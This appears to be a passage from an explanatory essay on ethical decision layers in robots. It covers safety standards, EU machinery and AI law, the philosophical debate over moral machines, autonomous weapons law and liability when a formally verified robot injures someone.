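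The British guide BS 8611 recommends that designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or over-reliance on a robot, and assess and reduce them much as they would physical hazards. It sets no pass mark. IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines measurable levels of transparency, with separate scales for groups such as users, certifiers and accident investigators. A BDI agent should reach the higher levels more easily than a neural network because its beliefs and reasons are stored explicitly, but a robot that disregards harm to people could also score well if its reasoning is easy to inspect.

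ISO began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively, including humanoids. It addresses the problem Ding and colleagues measured, that such a robot can fall when it loses power. The standard concerns stability, so a humanoid could meet it with any ethical policy or none.

None of these documents gives a manufacturer credit for proving that a robot behaves ethically. This is partly reasonable, since a standard can't reward compliance with an ethical specification until people agree on one. But it means that verifying the ethical layer doesn't help a company with certification unless the company presents that layer as a safety function.

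### What European law asks for

The main EU law for most robots will be the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer must show that it meets the law's essential health and safety requirements. The law excludes motor vehicles, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that the original proposal also excluded machinery made for military or police purposes.

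CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* describes the new requirements for autonomous mobile machines. A machine must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. If it has a human supervisor, it must send them alerts and let them stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. An ethical layer would presumably have to give way to these requirements, so a robot on its way to keep somebody from falling into a hole would stop if its supervisor told it to.

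An outside body must assess six categories of machinery. According to a European Parliament summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the rule also covers machines with such systems built in, although its text never mentions AI. On this wording, a robot's learned obstacle detector could need an outside assessment, but a layer that ranks people's lives using a fixed set of hand-written rules would not, because those rules don't evolve.

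The text on EUR-Lex (2026) also requires manufacturers to warn users about any risks that remain after they have made the design as safe as they can, and to list those risks in the instructions. A proof's assumptions can serve as a first draft of that list. If the motion theorem assumes a dry floor and nobody running, the instructions should mention both.

The EU's AI Act will matter less directly than many people expected. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, its obligations for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery, however, will only have to meet the safety rules for its own sector, which must give equivalent protection, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending regulation on EUR-Lex therefore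 requires the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that although manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards until then, standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. Hardly any of these standards exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

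An ethical layer that blocks dangerous actions seems to count as high-risk AI under the EU AI Act. The amendments narrowed the term "safety component", but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it still covers AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. However, the preamble to the original act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which describes a simple priority table quite well. A layer that uses a theorem prover to draw its own conclusions is more likely to count. The act may therefore be less likely to cover layers that are easier to verify.

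German traffic law comes closest to prescribing an ethical policy. The 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when it can't avoid all harm, and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Engineers could formalise and verify both rules. The act doesn't require them to, and it leaves open what the car should do if one option endangers one person and another endangers five.

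### Should robots have an ethical layer at all?

Some philosophers think manufacturers should leave ethical reasoning out of robots. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that the reasons researchers give for building machines that reason morally are unconvincing.

One reason given for building robots that reason about ethics is that robots will inevitably work in hospitals, homes and war zones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that they will, but deny that a machine needs a morally serious role just because it works in such a place. A therapy dog in a care home needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, the AI system Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the human operator, who makes the decision.

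Another reason given for building moral robots is that robots could hurt people. Lawnmowers, lifts and ovens can also hurt people, and engineers have made them safer with guards, door sensors and warning lights, or by restricting where people use them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond to the argument that robots are becoming too complex to predict by saying that unpredictability does no harm in a restricted setting. Nobody could foresee the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, for example, but it could only place stones on a board. They also object to the word "moral" because it invites people to think that a robot cares about them.

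Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that the overall case for responsibly developing such machines for certain contexts is strong. Using Moor's categories, they say that everyone wants implicit ethical agents, which are machines with safety built in, and that van Wynsberghe and Robbins in effect want designers to stop there. Moor's explicit ethical agents needn't be sophisticated. Formosa and Ryan's example is a car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They think engineers could build a simple version now, but treat whether engineers should do so as a separate question.

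Supporters of building ethics into robots argue that people agree about much of ethics despite their disagreements. They point out that every plausible theory condemns killing for fun, and that there is broad agreement on the laws of war and the principles of medical ethics. They also reject the objection that nobody can write ethics down as a computation, because programs learned to play Go expertly even though nobody could write down how. This comparison is weak because a game of Go ends with an undisputed winner, which gives a program something to learn from, while a moral decision often has no undisputed result.

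The open hatch example shows how far van Wynsberghe and Robbins's position can be taken. Researchers have built robots that work out when to intercept somebody walking towards a hole, but a safety engineer would cover the hole. A cover is cheaper, works when the robot is in another room, and doesn't require a theory of how to rank harms. Most hazards in a warehouse or a kitchen are like this, and a company that proposes an ethical layer should first explain why guards, lower speeds and a restricted area aren't enough.

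Their approach works less well when the robot has no harmless option left. The aircraft that is low on fuel has to come down somewhere, and it cannot consult a human if the radio link has failed. Its designers can rank the landing sites in advance or let the navigation software choose without a ranking. Either policy affects who gets hurt, but only the ranking can be inspected. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins might reply that ranking crash sites by danger to people is safety engineering. That is arguably true, but then the disagreement is mostly about terminology, because a short, fixed table that humans wrote, approved and verified is very different from the independent moral reasoner they object to.

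### Robots built to use force

A guard or a speed limit can't make an armed robot harmless, since harming people is its purpose. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, hoped that such robots would commit fewer unlawful killings than soldiers do. On this view a robot can be imperfect as long as it does better than the people it replaces. It doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

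Sean Welsh's book *Ethics and Security Automata* sets out a wider programme that covers weapons, police robots and civilian machines with everyday security duties. Welsh wants machines to demonstrate measurable moral competence by passing "reasonable person" tests, and to follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. One advantage over testing care robots on philosophical puzzles is that courts and armies have already decided many cases about the use of force. But an enemy will look for cases that the tests left out.

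The objections to armed robots differ in how much a proof could do about them.

**Distinction.** The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. A designer might try to prove that the robot never intends to fire at somebody it believes is a civilian:

G(B civilian → ¬I fire)

This allows the robot to shoot anyone it hasn't classified. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so the property should be

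G(I fire → B combatant)

Writing the rule formally helps by exposing a lethal difference between two sentences that sound alike, but the robot must still be right about who is a combatant. Suppose a town contains 100 combatants and 10,000 civilians, and the robot's classifier is right 99% of the time about each group. It will correctly identify 99 combatants and mistake 100 civilians for combatants, so more than half of the people it classifies as combatants will be civilians. The better formula allows the robot to fire at all of those civilians. Combatants who are surrendering or badly wounded are also protected, and surrender is harder to recognise than a uniform.

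Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Engineers can prove that a robot stays within a table of limits like the one in Arkin's prototype, but nobody knows which numbers belong in it. Human commanders have no formula either. The law requires them to judge reasonably in the circumstances, which a table written months earlier doesn't take into account.

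The philosopher Peter Asaro and the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns argued, on grounds of dignity, that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision, because no human has then considered whether they should die. Neither a proof nor more accurate sensors would answer this objection. But the objection may not apply only to robots. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference hasn't considered the people there either, and many of those people would presumably choose whichever weapon was less likely to kill them.

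In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible, since neither could control its choice, and pointless to blame the machine.

Arkin's hope also depends on how armies use the robots. If unlawful killings per attack fell by half, but governments ordered three times as many attacks because their own soldiers were safe, the total would rise by 50%. And a government that holds the signing key for an armed robot's software can change the robot's rules.

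The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a human to approve every shot. It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander set. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. If engineers change the system, they must test it again to confirm that its safety features still work. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the department can waive this in urgent cases. The directive doesn't require a mathematical proof, but one would be useful evidence that a weapon would stay within the limits on time and area,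 which are easy to specify.

No international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that governments put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

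The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and its president took the subject to the UN Security Council in a statement titled with a demand that no weapon put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC (2026)). If governments adopt that phrase, engineers will face the same problem they had with "keep away from people". It would be easy to prove that a human pressed a button before every shot, but the proof would also hold for an operator who had two seconds to decide and approved everything.

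### When a verified robot hurts somebody

Sparrow's argument applies to unarmed robots too, but it relies on nobody being able to foresee what the machine will choose, so verification weakens it. If engineers have proved what the ethical layer does with every combination of inputs, its choices are foreseeable, and the people who wrote and approved its rules can reasonably answer for those choices. The problem remains for the learned software that supplies the inputs.

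Suppose the warehouse robot swerves to avoid a worker and topples a shelf, which breaks the leg of somebody in the next aisle. Its records show that it obeyed every verified rule. Who should answer for the injury depends on what went wrong outside the proof:

- If the instructions required the employer to bolt the shelves down and the employer didn't, the employer is the obvious candidate.
- If the scanner reported a worker who wasn't there, the fault lies with the manufacturer or its supplier.
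- If the designers never considered people behind the shelf, the specification was bad, and the proof is no excuse for it.
- If the designers considered those people and accepted the risk, whoever approved that decision should have to defend it.

Product liability law can cover the broken leg in the last case even if nobody was careless, because liability doesn't always depend on carelessness. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if it meets its specification. If people are entitled to expect that a robot won't push shelves onto them, a proof that the robot followed its specification when it did so won't help the manufacturer much.

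A proof could even weaken the company's legal defense. A manufacturer that has proved how its robot chooses can't plausibly blame an obscure bug when the robot topples a shelf, as the maker of an unverified robot might. A lawyer could also present the proof as evidence that the company designed the robot to do it. This may discourage some firms from verifying their ethical layers, but it is also a good reason for regulators to want them verified, since a company that expects to defend its rules in court is more likely to read them closely beforehand.

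All of this assumes that someone can find out what happened. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognise them and doesn't brake. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with the driver. An explicit ethical layer could provide part of the missing record by logging how the robot represented the situation, which options it compared and which rule it used to choose between them.

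Before anyone gets hurt, the people who approve a robot could record who is responsible for each assumption in the assurance case. The employer might be responsible for keeping the floors dry and the shelves bolted, and the manufacturer for the scanner and the rules. If nobody will accept responsibility for an assumption, that is a reason not to allow the robot in the building.
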